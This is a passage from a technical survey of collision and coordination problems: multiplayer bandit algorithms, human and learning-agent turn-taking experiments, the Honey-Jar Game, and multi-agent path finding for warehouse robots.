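Because the testing phases double in length, there are few reports, and each is only one bit longer than the last. Without its constants, the bound on regret is

$$\sum_{k>M}\frac{\log T}{\mu_{(M)}-\mu_{(k)}} \;+\; KM\log T \;+\; KM^3\log^2\!\left(\frac{\log T}{(\mu_{(M)}-\mu_{(M+1)})^2}\right).$$

The first term is the regret from testing, which matches the planner's up to a constant factor. The second is the regret from getting started, and the third is the regret from sending messages, which grows more slowly than $\log T$. In DPE1, a 2020 algorithm that the survey describes, a single leader does all the testing while the others use the options that currently look best. As $T$ grows, DPE1's regret matches the planner's lower bound exactly.

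These results describe very long games. The logarithm of a million is about 14, while $M^3$ is already 27 for three players, so messages can easily add more regret than testing. Boursier and Perchet simulated six players and nine options worth between 0.89 and 0.90. Regret was still growing after 500,000 rounds, and they estimate that it would level off after about 40 times as many.

### When a zero may be bad luck

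A simple device may learn only whether its own message arrived, which researchers call the no-sensing setting. If the message didn't arrive, another device may have collided with it, or the channel may have been busy anyway. A device that receives a positive reward can still tell that it was alone, because a collision would have cancelled the reward.

Players can still send bits in this setting, but slowly. To send a 1, the sender stays on the receiver's option for $n$ rounds, and the receiver looks for an unbroken run of zeros. If the option has average reward $\mu$ and pays 0 or 1, a run of $n$ zeros occurs by chance with probability $(1-\mu)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\mu n}$. In a game of $T$ rounds, $n = (\ln T)/\mu$ is enough to keep this below $1/T$. When $T$ is a million, one bit takes about 70 rounds on an option with an average reward of 0.2 and about 1,400 on one with an average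 reward of 0.01. To choose $n$, the players have to know in advance how low the average reward of the worst option might be.

*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) gave the first proven guarantees for this setting, without using signals. It assumes that players know $M$. While everyone chooses at random, each player can then calculate how often it collides and correct its estimates. A player that has found the $M$ best options keeps choosing at random for a while, because stopping early would distort the others' estimates. It then plays musical chairs and keeps the first option that gives it a positive reward.

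Regret grows at most in proportion to $MK(\log T)/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the $M$th best option and the next. The method is slow in practice. Trinh and Combes calculate that even with two players, three options and a gap of 0.5, exploration would take more than 1.2 million of 2 million rounds.

*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (Huang, Combes and Trinh, 2022) removes the need to know $M$ or the quality of the worst option. The players first agree on one good option and then send signals only through it. To agree, they consider the options one at a time, and any player can veto the current one. Players who approve of it choose at random among all the options, while a player who objects stays on it throughout. The objector's presence cancels everyone else's rewards there, so a single positive reward from that option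 shows that nobody objects. With high probability, the players agree on an option at least an eighth as good as the best. Sending each bit still takes on the order of $\log T$ rounds.

An option's rewards may also have no fixed average. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent sets all the rewards in advance. The survey describes a 2020 no-sensing algorithm whose regret grows as $T^{1-1/(2M)}$, which is about 500,000 for ten players and a million rounds, ignoring constants. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026), mentioned in the previous section, reduces the growth to roughly $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 in the same example.

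### Players with different values or selfish aims

So far each option has been worth the same to every player. If values differ, players can avoid collisions and still get a low total. Suppose player 1 values option A at 0.05 and option B at 0, while player 2 values A at 1 and B at 0.05. If player 1 settles on A first, player 2 has to take B, and their total is 0.1, when it would be 1 if they swapped. Player 2 can't gain by moving to A, because the two would collide, and player 1 has no reason to leave.

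This bad assignment is a Nash equilibrium. Lugosi and Mehrabian give an algorithm that quickly brings players with different values to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but the example shows that such an equilibrium may be worth only a tenth of the best assignment.

To find the best assignment, players need to know how much the others value each option, and they can use collisions to exchange their estimates. In BEACON, a 2021 algorithm in the survey, players report only how their estimates have changed since the last report. This takes a constant number of bits on average, and regret grows at nearly the same rate as under a standard centralised algorithm.

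Selfish players can exploit such reports. For example, a player could understate its successes on a good option so that the others drop it, then use the option alone. The survey describes a 2020 defence for players who value the options alike. As soon as players detect a departure from the agreed routine, they punish everyone for the rest of the game. The most a player can gain by cheating then grows only logarithmically with $T$, and the group can still do about as well as a planner. Cancellation makes punishment easy, as it did against the bully, but it also helps a player that only wants to do damage. No algorithm can prevent heavy losses if such a jammer adapts freely to the others.

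### When colliding players keep some reward

Modern radios can sometimes lower their data rate and get a message through despite interference. In *Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision-Dependent Reward Distributions*, Shi and Shen (2021) study collisions that reduce the average reward without cancelling it. A positive reward no longer proves that a player is alone, so a receiver can mistake a 0 for a 1 or a 1 for a 0. Musical chairs based on rewards alone would also fail, because two players could both receive a reward and keep the same option.

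Shi and Shen treat collisions as a noisy communication line and protect each message with an error-correcting code. The simplest code repeats every bit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the game lasts a million rounds. By their formula, each bit of a ten-bit message needs about 135 repetitions if collisions lower the average reward by at least 0.5, and about 3,400 if they lower it by at least 0.1. Regret still grows as $\log T$, but with an extra term for the messages.

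They assume that a colliding player earns less on average than it would alone on even the worst option, so spreading out is still best. Without this assumption, sharing an option may be better. Suppose two options are worth 0.9 and 0.1 to a lone player, but two players on the first get 0.6 each. Together they earn 1.2 by sharing it and only 1.0 by splitting up.

*Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Zero Rewards on Collisions* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2019) covers cases where players who choose the same option can still receive some reward. It also allows an option to be worth different amounts to different players, and allows more players than options. The players test each option with one user, two users and so on, up to the number at which rewards fall to zero. They then look for the best assignment, which may include sharing. Regret over $T$ rounds grows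 only slightly faster than $\log T$, but if there are more players than options, each player needs a unique identity number from the start.

If one player wins each collision, signals may travel in only one direction. In one model in the survey, each option ranks the players and rewards only the highest-ranked one that chooses it. The winner doesn't notice the collision, so a lower-ranked player can't signal to it by choosing the same option. If one player ranks above another on every option, the lower-ranked player can never signal to it. This does no harm when the aim is a stable assignment, because the higher-ranked player's best option doesn't depend on what the other wants.

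### Does collision signalling exploit the model?

Boursier and Perchet describe their own method as "hacking" the standard model. They argue that players who start together and count the same rounds can in effect communicate. They think theorists should either allow communication openly or stop assuming that players are synchronised. They repeat the criticism in a later survey and add that real networks may have so many users and channels that exchanging messages would be impractical.

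Rules for real devices support this objection. In Europe, devices on one widely used radio band may transmit at most 1 percent of the time. If two such devices transmit in random rounds, both transmit in only about one round in 10,000, so they could hardly use collisions to send each other bits.

One reply is that networks could provide the synchronisation. Magesh and Veeravalli suggest that a mobile phone company could supply clock signals and identity numbers over a separate low-capacity channel. But devices with such a channel might be able to report their results over it directly, and then they wouldn't need to collide.

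The criticism is about the model's realism and doesn't affect the mathematics. The old lower bound, which includes a factor of $M$, holds for algorithms that don't use information from collisions. The survey describes a 2021 algorithm of this kind whose players, with high probability, never collide. The bound on its regret grows only as $\sqrt{T\log T}$, but it also contains a factor of $MK^{11/2}$, which exceeds 600,000 for two players and ten options.

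Boursier and Perchet also offer an algorithm without signals, DYN-MMAB, for players who join at different times and can't recognise collisions. Each player chooses at random until one option stands out as the best still available, then settles on that option the next time it gives them a reward. Other players later see a long run of zeros on that option and treat it as occupied. Regret still grows as $\log T$, but the bound depends on the inverse square of the smallest gap between the best options. If that gap is 0.01, the factor is 10,000, compared with 100 in SIC-MMAB's main term. Trinh and Combes found that their randomised learners had far lower regret than DYN-MMAB in simulations with players joining over time, although no proof guarantees this.

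## People and simple learners taking turns

Unlike the players in the previous section, people who want the same thing usually have no algorithm designed to keep them apart, and they often can't talk to each other either. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied how pairs of strangers cope with this in a game called the Battle of the Exes.

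Two people who have just broken up take their coffee breaks at the same time. The town has two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they choose different shops, one gets the better coffee and the other gets the worse. If they choose the same shop, both get nothing. This is the cancellation rule, except that a player who gives way still earns something.

Let the better shop be worth $a$ and the worse one $b$. As at the crossing, there are two unfair equilibria, in which the same player always gets the better coffee, and a mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to the better shop with probability $a/(a+b)$, which makes the two shops equally attractive. If the shops are worth 2 and 1, each player goes to the better one two thirds of the time and they meet in 56 percent of rounds. If the shops are worth 4 and 1, the players meet in 68 percent of rounds.

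Players who meet repeatedly can be both efficient and fair in two ways. They can take turns at the better shop, or they can follow a public signal. For example, suppose the shops are carts that swap places at random. If each person always goes to their own spot, they never meet, and each gets the better coffee about half the time. This is a correlated equilibrium, like the traffic light. Both solutions are conventions, since neither player gains by abandoning the pattern alone and the other pattern would have worked just as well.

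Identical players can also reach fair outcomes in theory. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) shows that requiring patient players to use identical strategies hardly limits their possible payoffs, although they can't sustain all of those payoffs in equilibrium.

### The experiment

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and put them into 284 pairs. Each player steered a triangle on the screen towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 4 cents in the high-stakes version. The program placed the prizes at random in each round, so players could use position as a signal. Pairs played 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes. Some dropped out or became inattentive, which left 223 pairs for the main comparisons.

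Some pairs chose simultaneously. Each player clicked on a target without seeing the other's choice, and the triangles then travelled there and could not turn back. Other pairs played in real time and could change direction whenever they liked while watching each other move. If one player reached a target while the other's triangle was touching the ring around it, this counted as a collision and both got nothing. Otherwise the first to arrive got that target's prize and the other player automatically got the remaining one.

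Efficiency is what a pair earned divided by the most it could have earned. Since only collisions lose money, this equals the share of rounds without a collision. Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness by counting how often each player won the better prize and dividing the smaller count by the larger. They measured stability by surprisal, which is low when earlier rounds make the next one easy to predict. The table shows the averages.

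| | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, low stakes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, high stakes | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Real time, low stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Real time, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Pairs who chose simultaneously collided in about 30 percent of rounds, and pairs who played in real time collided in about 16 percent. Both rates are much lower than the mixed equilibrium rate and the 50 percent expected from two players tossing coins. Real-time play was significantly fairer only when compared with simultaneous play at high stakes, in which one player typically won the better prize about twice as often as the other.

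### Why it helps to see the other player move

When players choose simultaneously, they can't correct a clash until the next round. When they move in real time, both can head for the better prize and one can still turn away before they collide. Turning away earns 1 cent instead of nothing, and once one player has turned, the other does best to keep going. This works because people differ in how long they wait before turning away, whereas two identical robots would turn at the same moment.

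Hawkins and Goldstone measured how much of each round passed before somebody gave way. Winning paid 3 cents more than giving way at high stakes, and 1 cent more at low stakes. High-stakes pairs held out longer at first, but after about a fifth of the rounds they had less conflict than low-stakes pairs. Many of them had settled on a pattern, so they no longer needed to fight over each prize. Low-stakes pairs relied more on working out each round afresh, which avoided collisions just as well but was harder to predict.

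They compare this to traffic. Drivers follow fixed rules about which side of the road to use, because a mistake could kill them, while pedestrians in a busy market dodge each other as they go. The experiment fits this idea but is weak evidence for it, because it compared only two levels of stakes, both a few cents.

Simultaneous pairs were more likely than real-time pairs to use position as a signal. This convention is simple to follow because each player only has to keep going to the same place, whereas alternation requires both players to remember whose turn it is.

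In *Learning, teaching, and turn taking in the repeated assignment game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2013) found that players often took turns, whether the conflict between them was mild or severe. Players who had done so successfully then taught turn-taking to new partners.

Alternation suits people who value the resource about equally. In the two-player experiments of *Which way to cooperate*, each player learned privately how much entry was worth to them, and entering lowered the other's payoff. Players with similar values alternated, but when values varied widely, players entered only if their own value was high enough. ALMA's agents behave similarly, holding on to a resource when they would lose a lot by giving it up.

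### Artificial agents in the same game

*Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated robots that play the Battle of the Exes. Each robot has reflexes that steer it towards prizes and away from the other robot. Before each round, a learning program chooses whether to aim for the better prize, aim for the worse one or rely on the reflexes alone. The program's only input is whether the robot got the better prize, got the worse prize or collided in the last round.

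In real time, the robots' efficiency was 0.86 to 0.88, about the same as people's. When they had to choose simultaneously, their reflexes were useless and efficiency fell to about 0.45, slightly worse than tossing coins. Robots with reflexes but no learning did little better than that in real time, so the robots needed both reflexes and learning. The learning robots' fairness was almost identical to people's, but this is less impressive because Freire and colleagues had tuned the learning program to fit the human data. Some pairs learned to take turns, while in others one robot always won. These patterns were much less stable than people's, with surprisal between 1.09 and 1.18.

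Early language models had trouble with alternation too. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes, a related game in which players have to choose the same option but prefer different ones. It failed to match a partner that simply alternated, though it did better when asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. The models tested in *FAIRGAME* (2025) ranged from largely uncoordinated to almost perfectly coordinated in the same game.

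### The Honey-Jar Game

With more than two players, taking turns requires a rota. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, study whether learning agents find one in the Honey-Jar Game, in which 2 to 10 agents compete for a single jar. Each agent starts two steps away. At every step, all the agents choose at once whether to move forward or stay, and they can see each other's positions. The episode ends when anyone reaches the jar, and the rewards depend on how many agents arrive together:

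- If one agent arrives alone, it gets 100 points.
- If several agents arrive but not all of them, each gets a fixed share. With $n$ agents in the game, this is $100/n$ in one version and $100/n^2$ in the other, however many arrive.
- If all the agents arrive, nobody gets anything.

Agents that don't reach the jar get nothing. A collision cancels the reward only if it involves the whole group, which is always the case with two agents. For example, with ten agents and a share of $100/n$, or 10 points each, two agents that tie get 20 points in total, nine get 90 and ten get 0.

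Agents that move or stay at random do surprisingly well in the Honey-Jar Game. With two agents, one arrives alone in 81.5 percent of episodes. By comparison, when two agents each toss a single coin to decide whether to request a slot, exactly one requests it only half the time. In the Honey-Jar Game, each agent needs two successful tosses, so one usually gets ahead. Random play is therefore a kind of random back-off, and it is hard for learners to beat. It does worse in larger groups, and with ten agents only 19 percent of episodes have a sole winner.

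### Measuring whether agents take turns

Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the agents with perfect alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in any $n$ consecutive episodes. Their main measure, CALT, moves a window of $n$ episodes along the record one episode at a time and gives each window the score

$$\left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n-Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}.$$

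Here $f$ is the number of different agents that reached the jar during the window, $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals, and $Y_\ell$ is the number of arrivals in the window's $\ell$th episode. The first factor falls if the same agents keep coming back, and the second falls if agents arrive together. CALT is the average over all windows and equals 1 when agents alternate perfectly.

Suppose agents A and B play eight episodes with the winners AAAABBBB. Each wins four times, so the totals look fair. There are seven windows of two consecutive episodes. The middle one, AB, scores 1. In each of the other six, one agent arrives twice, so $f/\tau = 1/2$ and the score is 1/4. The average is $(1 + 6 \cdot \tfrac14)/7$, or about 0.36.

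In the earlier example, A used a link for a hundred slots and B used it for the next hundred, giving a Jain index of 1. CALT for that sequence is 0.254, barely more than the 0.25 it would be if A won every time.

Averages can also hide permanent starvation. Papadopoulos and colleagues define reward fairness as the lowest total reward divided by the highest, counting only agents that got something. If A and B alternate perfectly and a third agent, C, never gets anything, reward fairness is 1. Counting C would make it 0 no matter how well A and B shared. CALT in this case is $(2/3)^2$, or about 0.44. Its square root is 2/3, which means the group does as well as if two of its three agents alternated perfectly and the third got nothing.

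CALT takes a long time to compute for large groups. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative, Rotational Periodicity, which combines each agent's number of wins with its average wait between wins. In the paper's tests, it was 6 to 20 times faster and ranked the groups of agents almost exactly as CALT did. But an average wait can miss a long monopoly. In the sequence AAAABBBB, A's waits are 0, 0, 0 and 4 episodes, counting the time after its last win. The average is 1, the same as under perfect alternation, so the paper's formulas give the sequence a perfect score.

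| Winners | Reward fairness | CALT | Rotational Periodicity | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| ABBAABBA | 1 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 2 |
| AAAABBBB | 1 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 4 |

Anyone who is worried about starvation should therefore report the longest wait as well.

### Learners that did worse than chance

The agents in the main experiments were Q-learners like those that faced the Bully strategy. Each learned separately, with no way to communicate. At first they acted at random 90 percent of the time, falling to 0.4 percent over the first three quarters of training. Training lasted 1,000 episodes for two agents and 385,281 for ten. The agents saw only everyone's positions in one version, while in the other they also had a memory of who, if anyone, had won alone in the previous episode.

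The table shows the results with a share of $100/n$ for ties. The other version of the reward made little difference.

| Agents | Reward fairness, no memory | CALT, no memory | CALT, with memory | CALT, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.315 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

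With two agents, one took over the jar, which reward fairness reflected. With three or more agents and no memory, reward fairness was above 0.9, although the agents alternated much less than random players. Rewards were even because the agents kept colliding, and most of the reward in the larger groups came from ties, which give everyone who arrives the same amount.

Reward fairness did not reveal this failure, but efficiency fell below the level of random play. Without memory, three learners collected 52 percent of the available reward, compared with 87 percent for random players, and ten learners collected 41 percent, compared with 44 percent. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the failure as invisible to traditional measures, but anyone who compared total rewards with random play would have noticed that something was wrong.

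Papadopoulos and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. An agent that gives way is rewarded only several episodes later, and only if the others give way in turn. All the agents are also learning at once, so each faces opponents whose behaviour keeps changing. They then stop exploring at the same time, which can lock them into a bad pattern that no single agent can improve.

### What memory changes

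Agents without memory can't take turns for a simpler reason. Every episode starts from the same positions, so once the agents have stopped exploring and their policies are fixed, they repeat the same episode forever. At best, the same agent wins alone every time, which gives a CALT of $1/n^2$, or 0.25 for two agents, 0.11 for three and 0.01 for ten. The learners score only slightly above these limits, probably because of the exploration early in training. Random play scores far above the limits, so these learners were almost certain to end up below chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that agents can represent a rota in both versions, but this seems to be a mistake for the version without memory.

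Agents with memory can take turns in a fixed order. For example, if agent 3 won last time, agent 4 goes next and the others stay put. The learners didn't find such a rule. Their CALT was 34 percent below random play with two agents, 74 percent below with five and 57 percent below with ten.

Memory raised the scores of the larger groups, tripling CALT with ten agents, but this may not mean that they learned to coordinate. Memory gives each agent many more situations to learn about, and agents in large groups never encounter many of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues, in their paper on Rotational Periodicity, suggest that this made the agents' behaviour more variable. Random play beats the learners in this game, so agents could score better simply because they were less thoroughly trained.

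### How much depends on the learner

The experiments used a single set of learning parameters and only two random seeds. Papadopoulos and colleagues present them as a documented case of failure and make no general claim about learning. They also tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. With three agents its CALT was 0.126, slightly below the 0.134 of the ordinary Q-learners. But this test also used agents without memory, so we can't tell from it whether a neural network would have found a rota.

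Other studies suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the learner. In the minority game, agents repeatedly choose between two options, and those on the less crowded side win. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), Q-learners in such games can coordinate optimally if their choices are moderately random and they value both experience and future rewards. If their choices are too random, they use the resources less efficiently than if they chose by coin toss. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairs of Q-learners learned to alternate in a real-time Battle of the Exes after the designers made them loss-averse.

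The main robustness check in the two papers on the Honey-Jar Game changes the reward rule but not the learner. Agents that arrive together split the 100 points equally, even if every agent arrives. Under this rule, CALT fell from 0.315 to 0.230 with two agents, fell by about 10 percent with three, and hardly changed with ten, so the low scores don't depend on the original reward rule.

Two agents get this result because a collision now gives each of them 50 points instead of none, so they have no reason to avoid it. CALT still counts the collision as a failure, although the pair collects all 100 points and neither agent has to wait. A low alternation score therefore indicates a problem only if agents lose something by arriving together.

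## Robots that want the same square

The agents in the Honey-Jar Game compete for one jar, but on a warehouse floor every square is a resource with room for one robot. A moving robot needs a new square at each step. It always occupies a square, including while it requests the next one, so it can block others even when it isn't requesting anything.

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested learning agents in two games on a grid of nine squares:

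| 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

Player 1 starts on square 1 and player 2 on square 3. At each step, both choose at the same moment to move up, down, left or right. Under the cancellation rule, if they try to enter the same square, both bounce back to where they were, unless the square is a goal they share. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) uses the same grids and gives a player a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 for any other move. A reward loses 20 percent of its value for each step of delay, and the game ends as soon as either player reaches a goal.

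In the first game, the players have to cross. Player 1's goal is square 9 and player 2's is square 7. Each needs at least four moves and has six shortest routes. Two such routes clash whenever both players would be in the middle column at the same time, which rules out 26 of the 36 combinations. The other ten are all Nash equilibria, because neither player could arrive any sooner. In five of them, player 1 is the first to use the middle column:

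| Player 1's route | Player 2's route |
|---|---|
| 1-2-3-6-9 | 3-6-5-4-7, 3-6-5-8-7 or 3-6-9-8-7 |
| 1-2-5-6-9 | 3-6-9-8-7 |
| 1-4-5-6-9 | 3-6-9-8-7 |

The other five are mirror images of these. Players who picked shortest routes at random would avoid each other only 28 percent of the time. If both players always moved sideways first, they would bounce off square 2 forever.

In the second game, both players' goal is square 8, and a move up from square 1 or 3 works only half the time. A player that gets square 2 reaches the goal two steps later. The other player's best option is to try moving up. If the move works, both players reach the goal at the same time, but if it fails, the game ends before the other player can get there. Getting square 2 is therefore worth 0.64 and giving way is worth 0.32, an inequality much like the one between the two coffee shops in the Battle of the Exes.

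Zehfroosh and Tanner count two equilibria here, one for each player that might take square 2. Hu and Wellman found three sets of equilibrium values, and the third presumably comes from a mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, with the rewards above, each player would move sideways with probability 0.82 while both are on their starting squares, and they would bounce back 68 percent of the time. Each could expect about 0.33, barely more than it would get by giving way.

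### How often the learners found an equilibrium

An ordinary Q-learner estimates the value of its own actions only. A Nash Q-learner estimates what each player would get from every combination of both players' actions. After a step from state $s$ to $s'$, it updates player $i$'s estimate by

$$Q_i(s,a_1,a_2) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_1,a_2) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma\,\text{Nash}_i(s')\right].$$

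Here $r_i$ is the player's reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\text{Nash}_i(s')$ is what player $i$ would get in the next state $s'$ if both players played a Nash equilibrium of the current estimates.

In the first game, all the efficient equilibria have the same value, so the learner's estimates are the same whichever one it assumes. Hu and Wellman's learners converged consistently in that game but sometimes failed in the second, where the equilibria favour different players. According to Zehfroosh and Tanner, Hu and Wellman reported a 79 percent success rate in the second game. Nash Q-learners were still more likely than ordinary Q-learners to find the best pair of routes.

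Zehfroosh and Tanner's own version changes an estimate only after the players have made the same moves in the same position 50 times. It reached an equilibrium in all 50 runs of each game, but took about 446,000 steps on average in the first game and 485,000 in the second, even though the games last only three or four moves. Both players see all the moves and rewards, so their estimates are identical. They can still act differently because the estimates have separate entries for player 1 and player 2, and each player knows which one it is.

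*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) uses similar grids, but a coin flip decides which player enters a contested square. Under this rule, neither player in the second game above would have a reason to give way, because a player whose opponent goes for square 2 has an even chance of reaching the goal whether it competes or moves up. If both compete, only the winner reaches the goal, and they earn 0.64 in total, compared with 0.96 when one gives way under the bounce-back rule.

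### Conflicts over squares and swaps

In larger systems, a planning program usually works out moves for all the robots, a task called multi-agent path finding. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) defines two conflicts that a plan must avoid. In a vertex conflict, two robots are on the same square at the same time. In a swap conflict, two neighbouring robots trade squares in one step, which would make them drive through each other.

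If robots choose their own moves and a controller refuses any move that would cause a conflict, a vertex conflict, in which robots request the same square, is a collision under the cancellation rule. In a swap conflict, two robots request different squares, each occupied by the other.

Suppose a one-lane corridor is six squares long and closed at both ends. Robot A travels from square 1 to square 6, and robot B from square 6 to square 1. Squares 3 and 4 each have a small bay beside them. After two steps, A is on square 3 and B is on square 4. If neither will reverse or step aside, each waits for the square the other holds, which satisfies all four conditions for deadlock.

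Now suppose both robots give way. A moves into the bay beside square 3 and B into the bay beside square 4. Each then finds the corridor clear and comes back out, so they meet face to face again. If both keep doing this, they are in a livelock. They can get past each other only if exactly one of them moves aside.

### Traffic rules fixed in advance

A designer can set a rule beforehand for who gives way. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who developed this idea in the 1990s, called such rules social laws. In the corridor, a social law might require robots travelling towards square 1 to use the bays. B then moves into a bay, A passes, and both arrive. But a steady stream of robots coming the other way could starve B.

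A stricter law can prevent conflicts altogether. On a four-by-four grid, it could define a loop through all 16 squares and require every robot to move one square clockwise along it at every step. Robots can enter each square from only one other square, so no two try to enter the same square, and neighbours never swap places. The robots don't need to communicate or even see each other. But a robot whose destination is one square behind it has to travel 15 squares to get there. On a 20-by-20 grid, the longest trip would be 399 steps, although a direct route never takes more than 38.

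Rules can also depend on the situation. *Towards a Flexible Air Traffic Management* (Resmerita, 2007) divides airspace into cells and gives a contested cell to the aircraft that would spend less time in it. If that is equal, priority goes to the aircraft that would leave the cell first, then, if they are still tied, to the one with more possible routes through it, and finally to the one with the shorter route onward.

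In one example, aircraft R, S and T could all be in the same cell at step 4. R and S would each spend one step there and T at least two, so the first rule puts T last. R and S tie on the first three rules, and the fourth puts R ahead because its onward route is shorter. Two aircraft in symmetrical positions would tie on all four rules, so the list would need a tie-breaker based on identity, such as a registration number.

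### Lending priority to the robot in the way

Robots that choose squares in order of rank can still get stuck. This happens if a low-ranking robot is standing on the square a high-ranking one needs, and a robot ranked between them takes the low-ranking robot's only way out. Operating systems have the same problem when a low-priority task holds a resource that a high-priority task needs, and a medium-priority task keeps the low-priority one from finishing. A standard solution is priority inheritance, in which the task holding the resource temporarily gets the priority of the task waiting for it.

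Okumura and colleagues apply this to robots. Their algorithm, PIBT, plans one step at a time:

1. Every robot that isn't at its destination adds 1 to its priority. A robot at its destination resets its priority to its own fixed fraction between 0 and 1. No two robots have the same fraction, so there are no ties.
2. The robot with the highest priority requests whichever available square is closest to its destination.
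3. If a robot that hasn't chosen a move yet is standing there, it inherits the priority and chooses next. It can't swap places with the robot that is pushing it.
4. If the pushed robot finds a square, both can move. Otherwise it reports failure and stays where it is, and the first robot tries its next-best square. This is the backtracking.
5. The algorithm continues with the highest-priority robot that still has no move.

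A pushed robot can push others in turn, so a request may pass through a long chain of robots.

Take a two-by-two grid with three robots:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B |
| Bottom | C | empty |

A wants to reach the top right, C the bottom right and B the bottom left. A has the highest priority, then C, then B. Without inheritance, A requests B's square and C requests the empty one. B is then stuck, because it can't swap with A and both other squares it could use are taken.

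With inheritance, A's request gives B priority over C. B takes the empty square while C waits, and A moves into B's old square, arriving after one step.

B and C are now on each other's destinations. Robots on such a small loop can only circle it, so their order never changes and the three can never all be at their destinations at the same time. PIBT keeps them moving, and each visits its own destination at some point. C gets there after two steps and B after four.

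### What PIBT guarantees

Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot eventually reaches its destination if every pair of neighbouring squares lies on a loop that passes through no square twice. An open rectangular floor and a one-way ring both meet this condition. The number of steps is at most the largest distance between any two squares multiplied by the number of robots. This limit is six for the three robots above.

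The proof shows that the robot with the highest priority gets closer to its destination at every step. Its square and the one it is trying to enter are on a loop, so robots in its way can shift along the loop, and the last of them can move into the square it is leaving. When it arrives, its priority falls below that of every robot still on its way, and another robot has the highest priority. No robot starves, because priorities rise while robots wait.

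The theorem doesn't guarantee that all the robots will be at their destinations at the same time, even when that is possible. This matters little in a warehouse, where a robot that delivers one package usually leaves to fetch another.

The theorem also doesn't cover dead ends. Suppose A and B run PIBT in the closed corridor, and A has the higher priority. A requests square 4, where B is standing. B can move into the bay or back up to square 5, and since both are equally far from its destination, the algorithm can choose either. If B takes the bay, A passes and both arrive. If B backs up, A pushes it to square 6, which is A's destination. B then has nowhere to go, so it reports failure and A waits on square 5. Both priorities rise by 1 at each step, so A always keeps the higher priority and they remain stuck forever.

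Robots that must turn before they can drive sideways cause another problem. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a pushed robot may agree to leave its square but spend the next step turning, so the square isn't free when the other robot needs it.

PIBT's main advantage is speed. On an ordinary laptop, it planned routes for 1,000 robots on a map with 43,151 open squares within five seconds. The routes were on average less than 1.5 times as long as the best possible ones. Planners that look for the best possible routes have trouble with even a few hundred robots.

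### Where other planners get stuck

Planners without such a guarantee can fail even with a few robots. *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods* (2026) counts a run as a failure if any robot misses its goal within 500 steps. Runs using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, failed 13 percent of the time on average. The rate was under 6 percent with up to three robots and over 15 percent with six or more. Three other planners failed about 20 percent of the time. Two sometimes found no route because other robots had reserved all the neighbouring squares, although waiting a few steps would have been enough. The third led robots into dead-end corridors.

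Learned planners also perform worse with crowding. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), increasing the number of robots from two to four lowered the average reward by 18 percent and doubled its standard deviation.

*Pairwise is Not Enough* (2026) examines the failures of a much larger learned system, with 128 robots in crowded rooms. Even in failed runs, 97.3 percent of the robots were at their goals at the end. The paper classifies the rest as follows:

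| What the robot was doing | Share of robots not at their goals |
|---|---|
| Moving back and forth between the same places (livelock) | 46.4% |
| Standing still for its last five actions (deadlock) | 3.4% |
| Neither, when time ran out | 50.2% |

A robot that stands still for five actions isn't necessarily deadlocked in the sense used here, since it may be waiting for another robot that is about to move. True deadlocks could therefore be even rarer than the table suggests.

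About 90 percent of the robots that weren't at their goals had reached them earlier and then had to move, as happens with PIBT. Only about 0.3 percent of all the robots in the failed runs never reached their goals. In a warehouse where robots got new tasks on arrival, most of these runs would count as nearly complete successes. Requiring every robot to be at its goal at once is also a much harder test for large groups. If each robot independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, eight robots would all succeed in 92 percent of runs, but 128 robots would all succeed in only 28 percent.

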